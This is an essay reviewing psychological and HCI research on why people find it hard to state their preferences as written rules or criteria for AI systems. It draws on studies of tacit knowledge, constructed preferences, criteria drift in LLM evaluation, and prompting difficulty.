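Asking people for reasons can also change what they think. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams of varying quality. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who had analysed the jams correlated only 0.11 with those of trained experts, compared with 0.55 for the other group. Wilson and Schooler argue that people write down whatever is easy to name, such as chunkiness, and then rate the jam by it, even if it had little to do with how much they enjoyed the taste.

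In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons made choices further from expert opinion, and so did those who evaluated every attribute of every course. Going through all the attributes seems to have made the courses look more alike. People who fill in long rubrics might have the same problem, though the study didn't test this.

Newell and Shanks have reservations about this experiment too, which they explain in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The students' ratings closely matched their written reasons, so the students did know the basis of the ratings they eventually gave. Most of them had also tasted all five jams before writing anything, which gave them time to forget or confuse the flavours. In an early version of the experiment, five students wrote their reasons straight after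 tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, but so small a group provides only weak evidence.

Agreement with experts is also an odd standard for a personal preference, such as how Maya wants her emails to sound. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead measured whether people were happy with their own choices. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home tended to pick a different type from students who did not, and were less satisfied with it weeks later. Wilson and colleagues accept that changing one's mind after reflection is not bad in itself and may be an improvement. The risk for someone writing rules is that her rationale accurately describes a judgement she formed only while writing it, while her next immediate reaction follows her old judgement.

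### Three principles, and who could state them

To show that somebody judges by a principle they can't state, a researcher first has to know what the principle is. The stocking study didn't establish this, but Cushman, Young and Hauser did for three principles about harm in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006), using pairs of stories that differed in only one respect.

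In four of the stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a man on a footbridge may die if they are saved. Evan pulls a lever that drops the man in front of the boxcar, so that his body slows it. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever that would have prevented it. Frank pushes the man with his hands. Dennis pulls a lever to send the boxcar onto a side track, which as a side effect drops the man onto that track. Evan differs from Jeff in acting, from Frank in not touching the man, and from Dennis in using the man's death as a means of saving the five.

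Visitors to a website rated each act on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. The researchers analysed the ratings of 332 people on 18 such pairs. On average, people judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, harm by physical contact worse than harm without it, and intended harm worse than harm as a side effect. The difference was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 pairs.

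The website then showed people up to five pairs that they had rated in line with a principle, reminded them which story they had judged more permissible, and asked why. The researchers were generous in marking the answers. A justification counted as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings, whether or not it was the difference they had in mind. They coded 526 justifications, some of which fell into more than one category:

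| What the justification did | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that could explain the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Named a principle that could not explain them | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a slip or invented facts | 10% | 32% | 29% |

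The same people, doing the same task, could usually explain one of their principles and usually could not explain another. This is some of the best evidence for the tacit view, but it also limits that view. People may still be able to explain a criterion they apply quickly, since most could easily explain the difference between acting and failing to act.

Contact was more awkward because many people could identify it but didn't want to defend it. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". Cushman and colleagues think that people judged by contact intuitively, worked out afterwards what they had done, and then rejected contact as irrelevant. A person writing rules for an AI system could do the same. If Maya likes drafts that make her sound slightly more important than she is, she may recognise this and still never write it down.

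The figures for intention warrant some caution because the average difference in ratings was half a point or less in five of the six intention pairs. Some people who rated Evan's act a little worse than Dennis's may have had no principle in mind, and some who said they had clicked the wrong button may have been telling the truth. But several of the contact pairs had equally small differences, and people explained contact nearly twice as often. The gap between the principles also remained when Cushman and colleagues adjusted for the size of the differences, though 18 pairs is a small number for this check.

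In a larger study, *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) asked people whether it was permissible to turn a runaway train onto one person to save five, and whether it was permissible to shove a man off a bridge to stop the train. Of those who answered first, 89% allowed the turn and 11% the shove. Among 330 people who judged the two cases differently and gave a usable justification, 70% failed to name any factual difference between them. Of the people who had read some moral philosophy, 41% gave a sufficient justification, compared with 27% of the others, but the two groups judged the cases almost the same way. Reading philosophy seems to have given some people words for a distinction they would have drawn anyway, although people who are good at explaining themselves may also be more likely to read philosophy.

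### The weights people use and the weights they state

Most judgements of AI outputs involve several criteria at once, so a person also has to know how much each one counts. Psychologists can estimate this without asking the person, using a method called *policy capturing*. The person judges many cases described by the same features, and the researcher finds the equation that best reproduces the judgements. If the features are $x_1$ to $x_k$, the predicted judgement is $b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$, where the weights $b_1$ to $b_k$ show how much each feature counted. The researcher can then ask the person to state their own weights, for instance by dividing 100 points among the features, and compare the two sets.

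Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed this research in 1971. Most of it concerned clinical psychologists reading personality tests and stockbrokers assessing shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies between people's stated and actual weights. People typically overestimated how much they relied on minor features and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that the stated weights were accurate at all. They suspected that the professionals were repeating what they had learned in training, and suggested testing this by asking them what weights a colleague would use and checking whether those answers were just as accurate.

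People are better at recognising their own policy than at describing it. In papers from 1989 and 1992, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty asked students to pick out their own policy from a collection that included other students' policies. Many more succeeded than would have by guessing, although the weights they had stated suggested much poorer insight. They were like Polanyi's witness, who can't describe the nose but can pick it out. Someone who fails to write a rule may therefore still be able to say which of several written rules is theirs.

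More recent experiments suggest that people know their weights better than the early research implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each with nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The researchers allowed for shortcuts that older studies had ignored, such as choosing by a single attribute. Reported weights correlated 0.80 on average with the weights that best fitted a person's choices, and 0.86 in a repetition with new pairs. When people chose between films, and later had to watch a trailer for one they had chosen, the correlation was 0.57. The researchers also described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

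Many of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that outsiders would do just as well. They showed other people all of a person's choices and paid them to work out the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People seem to know something about their choices that an observer can't infer from the same evidence.

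The evidence is mixed. Farber (2026) had 471 people choose between foods with nine attributes and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that, judging by their choices, mattered most to them. But each person made just 27 choices, so the estimates of how much each attribute mattered must be rough, and some of the apparent lack of insight may be statistical noise.

The experiments by Morris and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a general claim that people don't know why they choose what they do, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about Maya. The researchers told people from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and gave them the nine attributes by name. Nobody gave Maya a list of the qualities of an email, and finding the right quality to list may be what depends on tacit knowledge.

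### Unable to say it, or unable to say it yet

A person who fails to state a rule on demand may only need more time, a better question or a contrasting case. Cushman and colleagues describe people's knowledge of the intention principle as unconscious, or "at least inexpressible", but their experiment shows only that most people could not state the principle when a website asked them to. Cushman and colleagues state it themselves in one sentence, and philosophers have long discussed it as the doctrine of double effect. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the method for finding out what people can report. They still expect people to know things they can't report, because of other experiments and how the mind is organised.

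There is good evidence, at least for some criteria, that people often can't write an adequate rule by themselves when they need it, and that is enough to cause Maya trouble at her settings page. The objection distinguishes this from the stronger claim that no one could write a rule that captures what she judges by. None of these experiments establishes the stronger claim, and some are evidence against it. Pathologists' unspoken exceptions were written down as rules, and a captured policy is itself a written formula, though both depended on features that somebody had already named.

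If tacit knowledge matters, people's choices should carry information that their written rules do not. Maya could pick the draft she prefers in each of 200 pairs and then write the best rule she can. A program trained on 150 of her choices should predict the other 50 better than one given only her rule. If the modest claim is right, a skilled writer who studied her choices could close most of that gap by writing a better rule. If the ambitious claim is right, some of the gap would remain whoever wrote the rule. A gap alone would not show that Maya's knowledge was tacit, because she might have known what to write and not bothered. In that case, paying her to write a fuller rule should shrink the gap. Lai and colleagues have compared choices with instructions, and Spangher and colleagues have examined how much of a preference written criteria can capture.

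## Second explanation: people settle their criteria while looking at outputs

On some points, such as the tone of a condolence letter, Maya may have no standard until she reads a draft and dislikes it. If so, even a very skilful interviewer could not have got one from her beforehand. In the tacit view, by contrast, she already judges emails by some standard, even if she can't say what it is.

### Preferences made on the spot

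This view comes from psychological research on choice. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic compares people's preferences to the pitches called by a baseball umpire who says "they ain't nothing till I call them". He thinks that asking for a preference often helps to create it, so different ways of asking can produce different answers.

The classic evidence is an experiment with bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs such as this one:

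- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar.
- **Risky bet:** a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars.

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 for the safe one (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the risky one (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2). The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

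Someone who prefers the safe bet should want more money for it. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one. Few students chose the risky bet and priced the safe one higher. Students rated their preferences just as strong when they later contradicted them, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A $16 prize gives them a much higher starting point than a $4 prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. Slovic describes later work suggesting that people give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as their answer. When the prizes were cinema passes, dinners and the like, which are harder to convert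 into a price, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible flaws and designed experiments to deal with them, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals by using markets that repeated the task, gave feedback and harshly penalised inconsistency. So people can learn to be consistent, but Maya's settings page doesn't train her to be. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson related effects like these to the effort of deciding. To limit that effort, people use different mental shortcuts for different tasks, and the shortcut partly determines what they end up preferring.

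Reacting to a draft and writing a rule are also two ways of finding out what someone wants. Writing a rule may favour qualities that are easy to name, as Wilson and Schooler suspected with their jam tasters, while reacting may favour whatever stands out in the draft. The two could disagree even if each were consistent. For example, one student questioned by Lichtenstein and Slovic had made every decision three times. Each time, he chose a nearly certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600 but put a higher price on the risky bet, and he said he was satisfied with his answers.

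The students didn't create their preferences from nothing. They presumably all preferred more money to less and better odds to worse, but they seem not to have settled how much money to give up for better odds. Although emails are very different from bets, Maya may be in a similar position. She may be sure that she wants emails to be both friendly and respectful, but have no view on how much friendliness to give up for respect until she reads a draft that gets it wrong.

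### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed people forming their criteria while they graded AI outputs. The study was about automatic checks. A company may run the same prompt on thousands of documents, too many for anyone to read, so its developers write checks to catch bad outputs. A check can be a few lines of code that count words, or a question to another model, such as whether a product description is entirely positive. The researchers built a tool called EvalGen to help developers get checks that agree with their own judgement.

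GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain English, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. Developers can also grade a few outputs before they see any suggestions. GPT-4 then writes several possible checks for each criterion. While these checks run, the developer gives outputs a thumbs up or thumbs down and can explain what is wrong with the bad ones. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the developer's grades.

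EvalGen measures the match using the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, $C$, and the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject, $F$. The score is $2C(1-F)/(C+1-F)$, which is low if the checks miss many bad outputs or reject many good ones. In a trial on product descriptions, EvalGen needed only 16 grades to find four checks that rejected 73% of the bad outputs and 39% of the good ones, for a score of 0.66. An earlier tool that chose its own criteria scored 0.54 with nine checks. On summaries of medical conversations, the two tools scored the same.

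EvalGen uses grades to choose between checks, but not to change the criteria. Developers therefore have to know what they are looking for, and the researchers found that this was a problem when they watched people use the tool.

### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The nine participants had all built products or company software with language models. They spent up to 40 minutes thinking aloud as they wrote checks for a prompt. Most used one the researchers supplied, which told GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Six participants started by asking for suggested criteria, one by writing a criterion, and two by grading outputs.

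The participants worked out their criteria by grading outputs, even though they needed criteria to grade them. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

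Even the ban on hashtags was unclear. One participant, P5, thought it meant that if a tweet said "#Nike", the model should not list Nike at all. Another, P9, wanted Nike listed without the # sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked only for the # sign. This suited P9 but not P5, and more grades from P5 could not have helped because all the candidate checks had the same fault. P5 worked out what the criterion should mean only after grading several outputs, and a third participant, P7, said of the same problem, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

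When asked whether the checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. The grades were not always sincere either, as one participant, P8, twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

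The study shows directly that people refine their criteria as they grade, although nine people are too few to say how common this is. It gives weaker support to Shankar and colleagues' other conclusion, that some criteria depend on the outputs a person sees, which would make it impossible to define them completely in advance. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is a good example, since nobody would have had a reason to relax the rule if the model had never broken it. But those two participants may have lowered their expectations of GPT-3.5 without changing their minds about what a good output was. The study also had no comparison group that saw different outputs for the same task, so it can't show that different outputs would have led to different criteria.

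The researchers doubt that people's criteria would have settled with more time. They compare grading to the law, where new cases keep coming up that earlier decisions don't settle. This is plausible, but no session lasted longer than 75 minutes, so the study couldn't test whether criteria settle over a longer period.

The task may have made drift more likely. Few people have firm views on proper nouns in descriptions of tweets, and most participants started from criteria that GPT-4 had suggested, so some of their revisions may have corrected criteria they never fully held. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues avoided the problem of suggested criteria by having six people write their own for a hospital chatbot as they read 50 of its replies. The six began with what they expected to matter, then added criteria when their list missed something and redefined others when a reply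 didn't fit. They also had trouble explaining their reactions. One objected to a reply containing "it sucks" but could say only that the replies "should not be like that". Evidently, criteria drift and tacit knowledge can both affect the same person within twenty minutes.

### What experts added after seeing the answers

People with years of experience should have more settled criteria. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had received dietary advice or help with their studies. For tasks such as recommending a breakfast or giving an algebra hint, participants first spent about ten minutes per task writing criteria after reading only the prompt. They then spent about fifteen minutes reading three AI answers and revising or adding to their criteria. Five language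 models did the same exercise.

The experts could write many criteria before seeing the answers. Dietitians set limits for added sugar, minimum amounts of protein and fibre, and acceptable calorie deficits. Teachers specified which solution strategies a hint should mention. Yet the experts wrote slightly more criteria after seeing the answers than before, and many of the new ones were about presentation. Dietitians wrote no criteria beforehand about whether an answer was easy to understand, but averaged 4.2 afterwards.

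Some additions corrected mistakes. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against both. Others asked for something an answer had already done well. When one answer began by calling a cereal a poor choice for the user, a dietitian added that answers should say "right away" whether a food is an ideal choice. This second kind made the lists more alike, since experts, lay users and models all started asking for features they had just seen. The models added little else, and no criteria about missing or incorrect information.

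Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether they observed real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a model matches its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. The dietitian may have discovered that she values an immediate verdict, or she may have written it down because it was in front of her. To guard against this influence, the researchers recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and review them afterwards. They cite advice that teachers prepare a rubric before marking, whereas Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often revise their rubrics as they discover common errors. Both practices make sense if seeing outputs can help people discover what they care about but can also distract them from it.

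People might have thought of some of the new criteria even without reading any answers. The design can't rule this out, because everyone had answers to read during their second, longer session with each task.

### Ten questions about a sweater

Shopping provides a simpler test because a product has fixed features that a researcher can ask about one at a time. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that most shopping agents, AI systems that find products through conversation, wrongly assume that customers already know what they want. They adapt a distinction from economics to classify features by what shoppers need before they can judge them. Most shoppers can state a budget if asked, but they may have to see some necklines before they know which they prefer. They may need someone to explain the difference between two fabrics, such as viscose and lyocell, before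 they can choose.

The researchers asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater, then asked them about ten of its features, including price, colour, material, neckline and shoulder style. For each feature, people could state a preference, say they didn't care, or say they weren't sure and ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone was unsure about at least one feature, and 44% asked for examples of some features and explanations of others. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after seeing the examples they had requested, and 75% of the time after an explanation.

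Everyone was unsure at least once, but that would include someone who answered nine of the ten questions immediately. The sample was also young and recruited by word of mouth, and only seven people said they were very familiar with sweaters. It is still informative that people differed over which features they were unsure about. Apart from gender, no feature got the same kind of response from everyone, so an agent couldn't rely on a standard list of questions that people can answer straight away. Explanations were mostly needed for a few features, such as shoulder style and whether the sweater had a belt or tie, and looking at more sweaters might not have helped with those.

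An answer given after seeing examples is still only weak evidence of a new preference. Saracay and colleagues counted any preference people typed, and didn't check whether those people still held it the next day or would have chosen a sweater that matched it. Seeing three necklines could also have influenced which one a person asked for.

The researchers then tested AI agents with simulated shoppers, who began with preferences about a few features and acquired others only when the agent asked, showed or explained the right thing. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all the preferences from the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to learn them in a conversation of up to five turns, the shopper ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. The other four models, all from the same period or earlier, had similar trouble. They asked questions and showed products, but none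 volunteered explanations. They also tended to describe products by features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced these with complete descriptions, the success rate of one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, rose from 36% to 46%.

In Saracay and colleagues' simulation, each shopper has a target item from the start, and its features determine what the shopper prefers. The conversation only makes the shopper aware of these preferences. Saracay and colleagues say that the shoppers construct their preferences, but the simulation could equally represent someone who is gradually reminded of what they want.

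### Made, remembered or borrowed

The same ambiguity affects all the evidence for criteria drift. A new criterion could be a preference the person formed on seeing an output, or one they already held and had forgotten to mention. The dietitian who ruled out the paleo diet presumably disapproved of it before the study and remembered to say so when she saw the answer. P7 had probably never considered whether "Nike" breaks a rule against "#Nike". Maya's case looks more like forgetting, since she would surely have said no if asked whether a condolence letter should begin with "Hey". Before the model writes anything, a checklist or a good interviewer can remind people of criteria they forgot to mention, but can't draw out criteria they haven't formed yet.

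Even a preference that someone forms while judging may not last. Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but returned to their original level within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They suggest that people construct preferences for the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions. If grading works the same way, a developer could revise a list of criteria during a session and disagree with it within a week.

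A repeated-grading study could separate these possibilities. The researchers would have people write criteria for a task they know well, then randomly assign them to three groups. One group might grade a set of outputs with many answers that are too blunt, and another a set with many that are too long. The third would spend the same time thinking about the task without seeing any outputs. Everyone would then grade the same new set of outputs, and grade it again a week later without seeing their earlier grades. Some people would also have to grade the same outputs twice with nothing in between, since people contradict themselves even when their criteria haven't changed.

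If the groups graded the shared outputs differently and still did so a week later, that would be good evidence that the outputs had shaped people's criteria. A difference that faded would be harder to interpret, because people might have formed a temporary preference, or the blunt answers might have briefly made them think more about tone. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could show some people from every group a list of all the criteria that anyone had mentioned. If the groups had been thinking of different things, the list should make their grades more similar. If the groups' grades agreed from the start, but people who had seen outputs wrote longer and more accurate lists of their criteria, the outputs would mainly have helped them remember.

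The existing studies fall well short of this. EvalGen's users attended only one session, and Szymanski and colleagues showed everyone the same three answers for each task. Participants in the sweater study did not answer the same questions twice.

Researchers can still test this view without settling how many of their criteria people create and how many they remember. If people form some criteria only by judging outputs, a specification they write before seeing any will be incomplete, however skilled they are. The dietitians had twelve years of experience on average and still found more to add, although Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the additions led to better judgements. A stricter test would give expert writers equal time to produce a specification, let only half of them see outputs first, and compare the specifications on held-out cases. If the view is right, the writers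 who saw outputs should do better, and extra pay or training for the others should not close the gap. If it did, the others probably had the missing criteria all along but had trouble writing them down.

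## Third explanation: people know what they want, but writing it for a machine takes skill and effort

Maya knew before she read the letter to Priya that condolences shouldn't open with "Hey", and she could easily have said so, but she left it out of her rule. According to the third explanation, most failures are like this. People know their criterion and could explain it to a friend, but writing it down for a model is a separate task. Maya has to guess what the model will do if she says nothing, decide which of her many expectations to state, and find words that have the effect she intends.

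A human assistant would spare Maya most of that work. Someone told on their first day to keep emails informal would still write a serious letter to a grieving colleague. The difficulty depends on the reader as well as the writer, and it should shrink when either improves. Criteria drift, by contrast, would trouble Maya just as much with a human assistant, because she would not know what to tell either one.

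### Ten people and a recipe chatbot

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched ten people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot by rewriting its prompt. The chatbot used a version of GPT-3 to talk a cook through a recipe. The researchers' tool let participants test each change systematically, but they mostly tried things as they occurred to them and drew firm conclusions from very few attempts. They tended to consider a problem solved if an instruction worked once, and to decide that the model couldn't do what they wanted if it failed once.

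One trial is poor evidence of whether an instruction works, because a model's replies vary even between identical requests. Suppose an instruction works 60% of the time. If ten people each try it once, about six will keep it and trust it too much, and about four will discard it even though it works more often than not. Maya made a similar mistake when she liked a few emails to close colleagues and concluded that her rule was good.

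The participants also wrote to the model as they would to a person. They were polite, expected that saying something once would be enough, and preferred to describe what they wanted rather than give examples. Some avoided more effective techniques even after the interviewer recommended them and showed that they worked.

These are mistakes about how the model behaves, so they fit the third explanation well. But people also had trouble getting started. The researchers compared this to the known problem of novice programmers not knowing what they want the computer to do, which sounds more like the second explanation. The sample was small, and the model is now several generations old. Current models follow plain instructions much more reliably, so people probably lose less by leaving out examples, but judging a rule by a single reply is still a mistake with any model.

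### What a prompt adds to the task

Software designers have long used the psychologist Donald Norman's distinction between two obstacles: working out how to make a system do something (the gulf of execution) and working out what it has done (the gulf of evaluation). Chatbots remove much of the first obstacle because people can ask for things in their own words. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that they also create a new, earlier obstacle, which is turning a loose goal into a definite request.

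The paper's example is a toast for a friend called Taylor. "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce something usable but generic. A better prompt would mention the friendship, the retirement party, a length of five minutes, some humour and Taylor's future on the golf course. To write that prompt, a person has to plan the speech almost as if they were writing it themselves, which is much of the work they hoped to hand over.

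A person planning what to ask for may not know which choices they have to make for the model, or may know but phrase them in a way that the model misinterprets. Someone who skips the planning has nothing to compare the result with, so they will struggle to say whether the model could have done better.

The last of these problems fits the second explanation better than the third. A person who can't judge a toast because they never thought about what should be in it doesn't yet have a criterion to write down. Subramonyam and colleagues also observe that people find it hard to give instructions for very familiar tasks, such as making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, without doing them. That sounds more like tacit knowledge. The gulf of envisioning is therefore a good description of why prompting is hard, but it doesn't favour one explanation over the others.

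*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) describes similar work in terms of metacognition, people's monitoring and control of their own thinking. When Maya writes to a senior colleague herself, she adopts a respectful tone without having to describe it. To get that tone from a model, she first has to notice that she wants it. She may also have to split the job into parts, such as combining her notes, cutting them to two paragraphs and then adjusting the tone.

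If the reply is bad, she has to work out why. Her prompt may have been vague, the model may be bad at this kind of task, or she may have been unlucky and would get a better reply by asking again. Each problem requires a different next step, so she needs a realistic idea of how good her prompting is and has to be willing to drop an approach that isn't working. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare this to managing a team.

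They also distinguish these demands from mental effort in general. Typing a prompt takes more effort than speaking it, for example, but no more self-examination. An overall NASA-TLX score would combine the two, so a tool could lower the score by reducing typing while leaving people just as unsure what to ask for.

Both papers are mainly arguments based on earlier research, and the user studies they cite involved models from 2023 or before. Subramonyam and colleagues wrote, for instance, that slight changes in wording could significantly change the output, which may be less of a problem now. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the broader problem, the gulf of envisioning, as a core challenge.

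### Wrong words or missing information

People who accept the third explanation can still disagree about what goes wrong in the writing. Writers might phrase their instructions badly, or they might leave out information the model needs.

Students learning to program tend to blame their phrasing when a prompt fails. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, studied 120 of them and found that they struggled both to write and to edit prompts. Many thought they lacked the right technical vocabulary. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, tested that belief on 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course.

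Each student saw the name of a function and a few examples of inputs with the correct outputs, then described in English what the function should do. A model wrote the code, and the system ran it on the examples. If the code failed, the student could edit the description or give up. This setting is useful because the examples fixed what counted as correct, so the students had no personal taste to express and no reason to change their criteria.

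One task was to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. A student described the multiplication and addition correctly, if clumsily, but the code failed some of the tests. The code passed after the student added that the result should have no more than two decimal places, so the failure came from the missing detail, not the clumsy wording.

To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues swapped technical terms in the students' prompts for near-synonyms and gave both versions to two newer models. Replacing a student's odd term with the standard one did not reliably raise the success rate. Some swaps away from the standard term lowered it, especially when the new term meant something else to a programmer. For example, calling a list a "set" lowered the success rate because a set is a different kind of data.

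The researchers also had experienced teachers list the pieces of information, or clues, that each task required. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. Students who kept getting the same wrong results had usually left out a clue, but most of their edits only reworded or adjusted what they had already written. Only 30% of the attempts with these repeated wrong results eventually succeeded, compared with 72% of the others.

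The figures for clues are less conclusive than they look. The teachers based their lists partly on what successful prompts contained, so some of the link between clues and success comes from how the lists were made. Nobody added missing clues at random either, so better students may also have produced some of the link by including more clues and describing them more clearly. The vocabulary experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed only one term in the prompt. It suggests that students were wrong about why their prompts failed, the kind of mistake Nisbett and Wilson would have expected.

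For preferences, the two kinds of fault are harder to separate. We could say that Maya's "informal" was the wrong word for short sentences and no preamble, as with "set" and "list", or that she left out what she meant by it. Either way, she would need to add information to fix the rule. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the chatbot user who lacked "the right adjectives" might have done better to tell the model who would read the text and why, instead of looking for adjectives.

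### One project, two readers

If the difficulty comes partly from writing for a machine, we would expect people to write differently for a machine than for a person. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to do both. Each participant chose a project that would take a few months, then spent 20 minutes describing it for a new human colleague and 20 minutes describing it for an AI system. The researchers gave no advice on how to write for either reader, partly to see what participants would add. All the participants had a lot of experience with AI tools that work for long periods on their own.

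The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. Both usually explained the project's purpose and set goals and milestones. Those for the AI also tended to prescribe exactly what it should produce, which sources it should use and when it should stop and ask. One designer wanted a daily report on what the AI had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed.

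Another participant, who was planning a home renovation, told the AI to consult the city's planning department. He wouldn't have told a human expert to do this. If an expert didn't know to do it, he said, "I shouldn't hire them in the first place". A software engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain. He expected a colleague to realise that the project needed something simple.

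This supports the third explanation quite directly. People could state many of the expectations they normally leave unsaid, and did so when they thought the reader needed them. They had also learned to expect misunderstandings, like a developer quoted by Tankelevitch and colleagues who wrote instructions for a coding model "as precisely as I would for a stupid collaborator".

But Petridis and colleagues never gave the specifications to an AI or a colleague, so nobody knows whether the extra words were necessary or sufficient. Some of the difference in length also had nothing to do with how well the AI would understand. Participants thought of a colleague's attention as scarce and an AI's as unlimited, so they cut material for the colleague and included more for the AI. Some participants also said that people often don't know clearly what they want at the start of a project. They wanted an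 AI that would help them find out, and describing their existing wishes more skilfully wouldn't do that.

### When it makes sense to leave something out

A rule may not save enough time to justify writing it. Suppose a rule takes Maya three minutes to write and saves her 20 seconds of editing each time it applies. She has to use it nine times to recover the time she spent writing it. A rule about everyday emails to her team might reach nine uses in a few days. If she writes one condolence letter a year, an exception for bereavement that takes as long to write and saves as much time per use would need nine years. She could know exactly what the exception should say and still be right not to write it, provided she reads the letters before she sends them.

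The calculation changes if a rule sometimes misfires. Let $C$ be the time it takes to write the rule, $s$ the time it saves per use, $p$ the chance that it misfires and $d$ the time needed to repair the damage. The rule breaks even after $C/(s - pd)$ uses. If Maya's rule misfires once in 20 uses and each misfire takes her five minutes to repair, she loses an average of 15 seconds per use. Her net saving falls from 20 seconds to 5, and she needs 36 uses to break even. If it misfires once in 15 uses, her net saving is zero and she never breaks even. A hastily written rule can therefore be worse than no rule, and she may use it many times before she finds out.

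Lawmakers have a similar choice, which Kaplow analysed in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A law can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour (a rule), or it can forbid driving at an excessive speed and leave the courts to decide what was excessive (a standard). A rule takes lawmakers more work to write, but a standard takes drivers and courts more work each time they interpret it. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and in much the same form, and standards suit those that are rare or varied. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates the question of when to do this work from the question of how detailed a law should be.

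"Be informal" is closer to what Kaplow calls a standard, because it leaves the model to decide what informality requires in each email. This can be a sensible way to save effort, but only if whoever applies the standard understands its purpose. A court enforcing "be informal" would probably have asked why Maya wanted it, whereas her assistant applied it even to an email about a death in the family.

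Economists and lawyers have also studied why contracts leave so much out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems to human contracts, which it calls "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". An employer who pays someone to carry boxes across a room doesn't mention the vase in the way, but the worker walks round it because law, custom and common sense fill in what the agreement leaves out. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Since nobody is likely to write a complete set of instructions, the paper suggests working on AI that can fill in the gaps as people do.

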